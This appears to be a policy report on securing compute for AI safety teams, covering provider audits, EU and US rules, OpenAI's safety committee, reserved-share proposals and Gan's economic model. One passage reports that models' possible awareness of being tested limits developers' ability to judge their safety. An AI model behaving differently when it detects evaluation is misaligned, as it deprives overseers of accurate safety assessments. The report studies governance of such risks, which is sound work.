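A developer could get around this by giving its safety team its own account with each provider. Suppose Anthropic assigned 10,000 chips to such an account for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The provider could confirm that the account existed all month and had used, say, 6.5 million of those hours, but not that the team had used them for safety research rather than lending them to colleagues. An evaluator inside Anthropic could check a sample of the jobs, and the provider's records would make it hard for Anthropic to overstate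 the total.

No single provider could check all of Anthropic's compute use, because the company buys from several. Amazon could see a safety account on its own chips but not the capacity that Anthropic rents from Google or SpaceXAI. Somebody would have to combine the providers' records and count different types of chips fairly. Anthropic would also be right to worry about what the providers learned, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI all have their own AI models and a detailed record of Anthropic's training would be valuable to them. An independent auditor could collect the data and publish only totals.

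This kind of check will be less useful if developers operate more of their own hardware. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease on a large data centre campus in Kentucky and is designing its own chips. A landlord can measure a building's electricity use but knows much less about the computing inside than a cloud provider does. Google DeepMind's cloud provider belongs to the same corporate group, so outsiders would have little reason to rely on its confirmation.

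### More revenue can also mean more compute for safety

The main argument for large investors and contracts is that they increase the compute available to everyone, including safety teams. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument when Anthropic's shares began trading. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and said that its stronger finances made it more determined to do the right thing.

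A safety team can get more compute from a small share of a very large budget than from a large share of a small one. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic's safety work appears to use about $720 million of compute a year. To match that, a cautious company with a $1 billion compute budget would have to give safety researchers 72 percent of its compute, and it might have no frontier model for them to study.

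The SpaceXAI contract adds to the pool in the same way. The $720 million a year is about $60 million a month. If safety kept its share of about 4 percent, this supplier's capacity would provide another $124 million a month. Even if the share fell somewhat, safety teams could still end up with more compute than before.

But nothing guarantees that safety teams will keep their share of compute. Anthropic said it would use the money from its stock sale for general corporate purposes, and none of the reported supply contracts reserves capacity for safety. The purchase commitments can reduce the safety teams' share, because the company has to earn enough to pay for them. Safety teams benefit automatically only when the company has idle chips, and a company that has bought too many will try to find customers for them first.

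Larger contracts also let the company train more capable models, which may require more safety research. Anthropic told investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. Researchers may have to redesign a test that a model recognises and run it again in a more realistic setting. If test awareness becomes a bigger problem in more capable models, a safety team could receive several times as much compute and still know less about the next model than it did about the last.

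Whether growth helps a safety team therefore depends on who decides how to use the new chips. Anthropic's share structure gives its founders unusual freedom to favour safety over revenue, and the November delay suggests that they sometimes do. The same structure leaves outside shareholders unable to make them do so. OpenAI's safety staff also depend on a board and a chief executive, who must satisfy investors before the company's own possible listing.

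## What can regulators require companies to give their safety staff?

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to guaranteeing compute for safety staff. Developers that sign it commit to giving the people who manage serious risks appropriate resources, including computing resources, but it sets no amount. American rules are less direct. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release, and California protects safety staff who report dangers. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. None of these measures appears to reserve a fixed amount of compute for safety research, and there is little evidence so far that they have changed what safety teams get.

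### The EU's rule on resources

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through society or the market. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

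Signatories promise in Measure 8.2 of the Code that their management will oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The measure lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computational resources, so a signatory can't meet it with staff and money alone. But the Code defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and gives no percentage, number of chips or method for calculating how much is enough.

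The resources go to people assigned responsibility for managing risk. The Code presumes that a large company has divided these responsibilities properly if it follows the pattern below.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent council | None beyond suitability |
| Managing the risks | Executives such as the head of research or head of product | They also run the activities that create the risk |
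| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Must not also run research or product development |
| Assurance to the board | A head of internal audit or similar | Has an internal audit function and outside help |

Staff who test models for danger fall under the third row. The required separation would give them a senior executive who isn't also trying to launch the product. In 2025, Jared Kaplan oversaw both safeguards and model improvement at Anthropic, which would not have met this condition. However, a company can depart from the pattern if it shows that it defines responsibilities clearly in another way.

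Researchers without an assigned role in managing risk have a weaker claim to resources under Measure 8.2. The measure covers risks from the company's own models, and an interpretability project that might produce useful results in five years doesn't obviously help manage any of them. OpenAI's Superalignment team might have gained little from the measure because it worked on controlling systems that did not yet exist. The second row could also work against safety teams, because a head of research who "owns" the risk can receive resources under the measure and decide how to use them.

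### What the Commission can enforce

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. According to the European Commission (2025), companies can use that chapter to comply with the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models. Meta must meet the same obligations but can choose how to show that it does.

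The obligations took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had to wait a year to enforce them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the actions possible from 2 August 2026. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that level, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, nearly three times the annual cost of the compute its safety work appears to use.

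But the Commission enforces the Act, which doesn't mention compute for safety staff. If a signatory gave its testers too little compute, the Commission would probably argue that the company had failed to assess its models' risks properly, and would use the broken promise as evidence. The Code states that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Commission's case would be easiest to make if the shortage had visibly damaged a required test, and much harder if the company had run every required test adequately but refused its safety researchers' other requests.

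### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent is a charity, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its October 2025 reorganisation. This let them negotiate over a single company's governance without waiting for a new law.

Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The committee can do more than enforce OpenAI's own framework. For instance, it could have halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the problems that OpenAI found in it, even though the framework doesn't track them.

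OpenAI also agreed to several terms that protect the committee's independence. A contract must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, who was Zico Kolter when the reorganisation took effect, can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware secured similar terms. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year the nonprofit was to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair.

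The memorandum doesn't require a safety budget, a minimum number of safety staff or a way for researchers to appeal to the committee. But a little-noticed term requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the services it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could in principle ask that board to demand staff and model access for a test that executives had refused to support. Compute isn't on the list of services, though the list isn't exhaustive. The services also go to the nonprofit rather than to the safety teams, who work for the company.

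It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever used its power to stop a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in the September 2026 decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Critics and supporters of the agreement disagree about how much a right matters if nobody publicly uses it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the reorganisation, counted the committee's powers and the mission-only rule as "silver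 linings". Weissman's point is strong because the same people held most seats on both boards. But a committee that can refuse approval may get executives to change a plan privately, which the public would not see.

The attorneys general can at least monitor the arrangement. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. An OpenAI researcher who thinks the committee is ignoring a danger has no right under the memorandum to sue, but could tell California's attorney general about the danger before the next meeting.

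### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, benefits individual safety staff most directly. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes much of a safety team. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can sue if the company retaliates.

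The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A safety researcher can therefore get a warning to the board without going through a manager. The law doesn't cover every conversation that safety work requires. For example, Tomek Korbak was in contact with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, before OpenAI dismissed him, but such evaluators aren't among the recipients the law names. The law might cover his internal warnings about monitoring, depending on what he reported and to whom.

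SB 53 has no rule on compute, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, and comply with it. A promise about resources could become enforceable if a company included it in its framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for a hypothetical developer, draws on both the EU Code and SB 53 and has a section on allocating appropriate resources. If a developer adopted such a section in its California framework and then failed to provide the resources, safety staff could report a breach of state law, although the company could protect itself by keeping the promise vague.

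Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits from 2028. An auditor might ask whether a safety team had enough people and compute to do what the company's framework requires, a question staff may find awkward to raise themselves. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It would mainly help safety staff by making the company publicly responsible for work they already do. Unlike California's law, it doesn't appear to have its own whistleblower protections.

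Some states have failed to pass such laws. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate after a house committee approved it without dissent (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

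Seven months after that letter, on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord sets aside no compute for safety. OpenAI counts its agreements with outside evaluators towards the accord, but those agreements promise compute only for the evaluators' tests, not for OpenAI's own researchers. A board committee could give safety staff another audience if the company lets them speak to it.

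### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July with Democrat Lori Trahan. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. The framework would have to explain the company's internal governance, but the list of required contents doesn't include resources for safety staff.

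Licensed verification organisations would also assess whether the largest developers' governance and risk controls were adequate. A verifier could decide that giving a testing team too little compute was a weakness, though the bill's definition of an assessment doesn't mention staff or compute. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules. A company of Anthropic's size could afford that for a short time, but a single violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, about half the value of the compute that Anthropic's safety work appears to use.

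The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Trahan is already rewriting it. On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so the change matters to safety staff who might benefit from the state laws.

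The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Three other House members, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of a separate proposal in November. Democrats won both chambers that month, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

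Some other proposals would protect individual employees or make them criminally liable. The *Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released before the FRONTIER Act, included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. If it passed, an engineer told to switch off a monitor could reply that doing so might be a crime. The penalties could also deter some people from taking safety jobs, particularly if they feared being blamed for a safeguard that failed.

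### Creating work that somebody must do

A law can increase demand for safety staff by requiring tests and reports. Signatories of the EU Code must run lighter tests on a model during development, assess it fully before putting it on the European market, and monitor it after that. They generally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. It can't reliably meet that deadline without staff who know how to investigate.

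The Code also affects how much compute a test needs. Its standard for rigorous evaluation includes large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions. If a risk depended on a behaviour so rare that a team needs about 30,000 uses of the model to detect it reliably, a company would find it hard to defend giving the team only enough compute for 1,000.

Rakova and colleagues' interviews provide some older evidence that outside pressure leads companies to act. But nobody has published data showing that a frontier developer expanded its safety team or that team's compute because of the Code or a state law. Anthropic's single sample week can't show an effect, and it came before the Commission could impose fines.

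Legal requirements also favour work that is easy to specify in law, such as pre-release tests, incident reports and security. Nobody can require a team to discover how to make a model honest, so companies may expand their compliance teams and give nothing more to researchers on less predictable projects.

### Giving staff a duty to cite

Safety staff who can cite a legal duty don't have to persuade every manager that their work is worthwhile. Under Measure 8.2, someone responsible for testing a model can ask for enough compute to test it properly and ask management to review a refusal. The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as enough independence for the staff who assess risks and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities. A company whose safety staff were afraid to speak would struggle to claim that it met these standards.

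Metcalf and colleagues' findings on legal liability suggest that executives have reason to respond when safety staff cite the Code. But their interviews, like those by Rakova and colleagues and Ali and colleagues, predate the Code, so none of the three studies could test whether citing it gets anyone more chips. Researchers could now ask safety staff how often they cite the Code in budget requests and what happens when they do.

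The argument is strongest when the duty is specific. A manager has little room to refuse a request for 30,000 runs to complete a required test before launch, but can reply to a request for "appropriate resources" that the company considers the current budget appropriate. The researcher can't take the company to court over that reply, because only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models. Threatening to report the company could also damage the goodwill that the researcher's other requests depend on.

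### Letting outsiders see the allocation

The Code gives the EU's AI Office information that journalists and investors don't have. By the time it releases a model, a company that has signed the Code must send the office a Model Report that describes, among other things, the access and other resources it gave its internal evaluation teams. The company can remove information only if national security law requires it to. The office can let the company send the report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report first.

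This covers evaluation teams, not safety research as a whole, so a company could describe a generous testing budget and leave out that it had refused every request from its interpretability group. Signatories must also keep records of their main risk management decisions and provide them on request, so the office could investigate further. The public sees much less, because companies publish only summaries and may remove sensitive commercial information. If the office compared resources across companies, it could privately tell a developer that its testers had far less than a rival's, but the developer's staff might never find out.

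The figures outsiders have come from Anthropic's voluntary disclosure and from people who worked on or with OpenAI's Superalignment team. The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily improve on this. Its July text uses a developer's total spending on AI development, including training, security and evaluation, to decide whether the developer is covered. A company could comply without separating its spending on safety from its spending on making models more capable.

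### Does compliance take resources away from research?

Safety researchers may end up writing Model Reports instead of running experiments, because they are often the people best qualified to write them. Each report must include test results, random samples of model outputs, descriptions of safeguards and a justification for going ahead.

This work takes up a larger share of a small team's time. Suppose ten people need four weeks for each full assessment and its report, and the company does six a year. That takes 240 person-weeks, or a little over five full-time jobs. A safety group of 200 would spend under 3 percent of its time on this work, while a group of ten would spend half. The Code reduces the burden by letting companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, cover several models in one report when their risks are hard to explain separately, and use more efficient methods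 if they can show that these work at least as well. It also lets small companies provide less detail.

Industry groups object more to inconsistent laws than to any one report. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that differing state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the association assumes would come from faster AI adoption, so the estimate doesn't measure how much time safety researchers lose to compliance.

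The compute needed for required tests could be a more serious problem than the paperwork, and harder to see. Suppose a company gives safety 6 of every 100 units of research compute, and required tests use 2 of them. A new law then doubles the tests, so they use 4. If the company keeps the total at 6, other safety research falls from 4 units to 2, while the published safety share stays at 6 percent. If it adds 2 units for the new tests, other safety research keeps its 4. Measure 8.2 supports adding the units, because resources that were appropriate before may not be once the same people have more to do. To find out whether a company did so, the AI Office would have to ask for the compute used on required tests separately from the compute used on other safety research.

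## Should a fixed share of compute be reserved for safety, and who would give it up?

No government appears to require AI companies to reserve a fixed share of compute for safety research, but researchers have suggested figures. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, ask for at least a third of AI research budgets. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, gives 25 percent of all compute as an example. The extra chips would have to come from those serving customers or those used for capability research. In an economic model by Gan, taking them from customers causes a smaller loss if customers can later use chips no longer needed for capability research, but plausible changes in the assumptions reverse that result. Any such rule would also have to stop companies from labelling capability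 research as safety research.

### What the proposals would count

In a May 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio and 24 colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they describe as comparable to spending on capabilities. The target is a share of money, and it covers interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A company could therefore reach a third mostly by hiring people, without giving its alignment researchers any more chips. Bengio and colleagues recommend audits and legal liability for AI developers, but they don't propose a way to check the one-third share.

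The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes that the U.S. government set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. In its example, a company uses at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The company can also donate safety compute to outside nonprofits. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its staff disagree about whether to impose them now.

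Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares. The customer minimum needs extra rules because a company could have an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would ask companies not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. It would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would raise the safety minimum once the rule seemed to produce safety results without much capability progress.

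The one-third figure is a share of research compute, while the 25 percent figure is a share of all compute. If capability and safety research together take 55 percent of a company's compute, a third of that is about 18 percent of the company's total. In the AI Futures Project's example, safety takes 25 of the 30 units used for research, or 83 percent. Anthropic's measured 6 percent of research compute is far below both one-third and 83 percent. A rule that didn't specify which total it used would repeat a weakness of OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

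In that example, nearly all the compute would come from capability research. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so a 70 percent minimum would probably give customers far more chips than they have now. The company might earn more in the short term, but it would fall behind any competitor the rule didn't cover.

### How Gan's model works

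Gan compares customers and capability research as sources of extra safety compute by asking how much value customers lose for a given reduction in danger. The model covers 18 months, from the point when AI can fully automate coding to the point when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. A company begins with 50 percent of its compute in capability research (x), 5 percent in safety research (s) and 45 percent serving customers (i). The shares must add up to the whole:

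x + s + i = 1

Every point added to s therefore comes out of x or i.

The pace of capability research is proportional to

(xK)^ε

where K is the company's installed compute, which doubles every six months, and ε (epsilon) determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Better models also speed up research, making it ten times as fast by the end of the period for the same compute. Gan sets ε to 1/2, so halving the research share cuts the pace to the square root of a half, or 71 percent. A company that kept its research share at half the usual level would finish in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay isn't longer because the company's total compute keeps growing.

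Safety researchers build up knowledge that makes a model of any given capability less dangerous. Compared with the starting allocation, they learn at a speed of

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)(s/s₀)^α

Here s₀ is the starting safety share of 5 percent. The symbol ψ (psi) is the part of learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what staff learn by studying models already in use. The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish. Gan sets both to 1/2. Raising safety from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute nearly triples s/s₀, but the square root of that ratio is only about 1.72, and half of the learning doesn't respond to compute. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.72 = 1.36, so learning speeds up by about 36 percent.

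At Gan's baseline productivity, safety researchers learn enough to halve the danger at a given level of capability about every eight months. If they learn 36 percent faster, this takes about six months. When the company develops models at full speed, half of the danger comes from the time spent at each level of capability, when a model has repeated chances to cause harm, and half comes from each gain in capability, however quickly the company makes it. Slowing down increases the time-based danger, but it also lets safety researchers learn more before the most capable models arrive.

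Gan then imagines a regulator who wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator accepts two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received from the company's models during the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late. The second limit is a proxy for the risk that a rival could overtake the company.

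### Why safety compute helps most when it comes early

Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if the company goes at full speed. Reserving a constant 14.8 percent of compute for safety, all of it taken from customers, lowers this to 57.7 percent. If the company can adjust its shares as capability rises, the best schedule that Gan found lowers the chance to 51.0 percent with the same total loss to customers. Under that schedule, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research, then reduces the share in steps to 5 percent by the time it is halfway to the final level of capability.

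Early safety research is more valuable because it reduces all the danger still to come. It also takes less away from customers, since the company has fewer chips early on and its models are less useful.

The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when more capable models could do much of the safety research. It therefore sees a weakness in constant compute shares, which slow development mostly at lower levels of capability. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety work is equally productive at the beginning and the end. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute would rise over time only if that productivity grew at least 3.2-fold during the period. That seems possible if AI agents take over much of the research, as Anthropic's nine-agent experiment suggests they might.

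### When should customers pay, and when capability research?

Suppose a company that already gives safety 14.8 percent of its compute wants to add one more percentage point. Taking it from capability research reduces danger about 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability. But it delays the end of the 18-month period by about three days, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company will no longer need for capability research.

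How much customers lose from that delay depends on whether they can use those chips. If they can, their share of compute rises from 35 to 95 percent when the period ends, so they lose a lot by waiting. They then lose about 68 percent more if the percentage point comes from capability research than if it comes from their own share. That outweighs the extra 25 percent reduction in danger, so taking the point from customers is the better trade.

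Customers might never be able to use more than their original 45 percent, which could happen if the freed chips were badly suited to serving them. In that case, they would lose much less by waiting. They would lose about 6 percent less if the percentage point came from capability research than if they gave it up themselves, and taking it from capability research would still reduce danger more. In Gan's baseline, the two sources break even when customers' share after the period ends is 63.5 percent.

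The table compares these allocations with the two proposals. The one-third row applies Bengio and colleagues' budget share to the research compute in Gan's starting allocation, with the extra safety compute taken from capability research.

| Allocation | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
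| Customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capability research pays, if customers can't use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| A third of research compute for safety | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | Not calculated |
| AI Futures Project's example | 5% | 25% | 70% | Not calculated |

When customers' losses are limited to 11.5 percent, the timing of safety research matters more than whether its compute comes from customers or from capability research. Once the company schedules safety research well using customers' compute, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. The source matters more if the regulator allows larger losses. Above a limit of about 30 percent, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers can use all the freed chips, because customers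 have so little compute left that losing more would hurt them badly.

### Where the numbers come from and what reverses the answer

Gan's November 2026 working paper has a single author. Gan discloses using Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all of its output. The paper's probabilities of catastrophe describe an assumed scenario and aren't based on evidence about how often AI causes disasters.

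The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". In the same example, regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan interprets this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research makes a large difference. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the best customer-funded schedule would leave it at about 58 percent instead of 51. If the risk started at 25 percent and the pause reduced it by the same proportion, that schedule would lower it to about 14 percent.

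These risk assumptions hardly affect who should give up compute, but the assumptions in the next table can reverse the answer. "In either case" means whether or not customers can use the freed chips.

| Assumption | Gan's baseline | Capability research should pay in either case | Customers should pay in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of compute at the start | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
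| Response of research pace to compute (ε) | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Exponent on the value of customer services | 0.5 | At 0.25 | At 0.75 |
| Part of safety learning that needs no compute (ψ) | 0.5 | At 0.9 | — |
| Productivity of safety research, relative to baseline | 100% | — | Below about 14% |

The exponent on customer services describes how quickly the value of extra compute diminishes for customers. At 0.5, customers who lose 22 percent of their compute lose about 11.5 percent of its value. A lower exponent makes the last remaining chips much more valuable, so customers lose more when those chips are taken. Gan chose the baseline exponent and did not estimate it from data.

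Losing one percentage point of compute slows a large research programme less than a small one, so the initial research share matters. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. But excluding free users and safety research could lower that figure to about 62 percent, just below Gan's 64 percent threshold for that conclusion, so the accounts don't settle where the compute should come from.

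The model also leaves out some dangers. It covers one company whose rivals never respond to its actions, and in the baseline the danger ends once AI reaches the final level of capability. When Gan tests a version in which the danger continues, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent in the worst case.

### Capability spillover and relabelling

A regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research will work. Gan therefore compares 13 versions of safety research. In some, it is less productive or its results apply poorly to stronger models. In three, there is capability spillover, meaning that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. Gan looks for one set of constant shares that performs reasonably well in every version.

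In the ten versions without spillover, that rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule that meets the 11.5 percent limit on customers' losses. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Spillover therefore matters more than productivity for a regulator's choice of rule, although productivity can matter more for the outcome. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chance of catastrophe stays near 97 percent under the chosen rule, but no other rule that meets the limit does much better.

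If safety research also improves the models, customers get better models sooner and lose less overall. A regulator who knew about this spillover could require more safety research within the same limit. In Gan's exercise, when customers can use all the freed chips, finding out in advance whether there is spillover eliminates the 5.9-point gap, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce it.

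Spillover also weakens a rule whose purpose is to slow development. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 percent for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research, which would double the compute effectively working on capability. Gan uses the same one-fifth rate. In Gan's equations, a company with 5 percent in capability research would take about 33 months instead of 18 to complete the period. Spillover would shorten that to about 28 months, removing about a third of the delay.

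A company could also relabel capability research as safety research. Gan's model excludes this by assuming that the regulator can observe what the company uses its compute for. In an invented example, a company reports the 14.8 percent safety share from Gan's model, but 5 percentage points of that are capability research. The true safety share is 9.8 percent, so learning speeds up by about 20 percent instead of 36. Capability research gets 55 percent of compute instead of 50 and advances about 5 percent faster. Customers give up as much compute as they would if the full 14.8 percent went to safety.

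The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could reliably catch companies using the reserved compute for capability research, because companies know more about their own research than regulators do. It proposes making companies publish the code and results from that compute. A company that used it for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors could mainly check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

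Publication could also make the safety research less useful. Researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's production systems because publishing the code could reveal trade secrets, and results from simpler systems might not apply to the real ones. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors to keep more details secret. Each exception makes relabelling easier, and although the auditors would have full records of the work and be instructed to make sure the company published any capability progress, they would still need enough expertise to recognise it.

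The AI Futures Project also considers a version without compulsory publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute was going to safety research and estimate how much the company's best models could gain from it. The government would then adjust the minimum share based on that estimate. This would protect trade secrets better, but it relies on auditors to make the judgement that the publication rule is meant to avoid.

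### Changing the price of compute instead

A government could also change the price companies pay for compute and let them decide how to divide it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, using a model in which developers race to build a new AI system. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, while more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that harms every developer.

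Whether a higher price helps depends on how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe. Suppose safety rises with safety compute to the power a, performance rises with performance compute to the power b, and each 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by about θ (theta) percent. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

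2^(a − θb)

If a and b are both 0.5, the factor is about 0.84 when θ is 1.5, so cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous. When θ is 0.5, the factor is about 1.19, and cheaper compute makes the race safer. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, raising the price of compute improves safety only if θ is greater than a/b. They suggest θ could be low for products such as self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are safe.

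Subsidising one developer can reduce or increase the danger, depending on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy can make a disaster very unlikely, because competitors can't keep up and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A small one can increase the danger by pressuring the others to cut corners. Favouring the most cautious developer can also help or hurt. It helps if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the competitors believe safety is far easier than it is, but it often makes things worse if the difference in caution is modest. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many numerical cases but did not prove them, and their result for very large subsidies assumes that the prize for winning is fixed.

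A general subsidy also leaves the safety team dependent on its employer, which can use the savings to improve performance. Limiting the subsidy to safety research would bring back the labelling problem. Giving compute to researchers outside the companies avoids part of that problem, since they have no commercial model to improve. ICFG, a European think tank, recommends redirecting investment in compute to AI safety research and to large specialised models for important scientific problems. Outside researchers would still need access to the companies' best models.

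A tax on GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, could raise the price of compute and fund safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether there should be such a tax. Jensen and colleagues' result suggests that the higher price alone could make a race either safer or more dangerous, so the benefit might depend on how the government spent the revenue.

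### Work that needs people and time more than chips

Some safety work needs so little compute that a large reserved share would be unnecessary. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that replicating METR's and Apollo Research's dangerous-capability tests might cost OpenAI about $25 million a year. Training GPT-6 is projected to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth or less to the cost. People who worked at AI companies told the author that most of the cost of testing would come from complexity and personnel. The estimate covers only a narrow set of tests.

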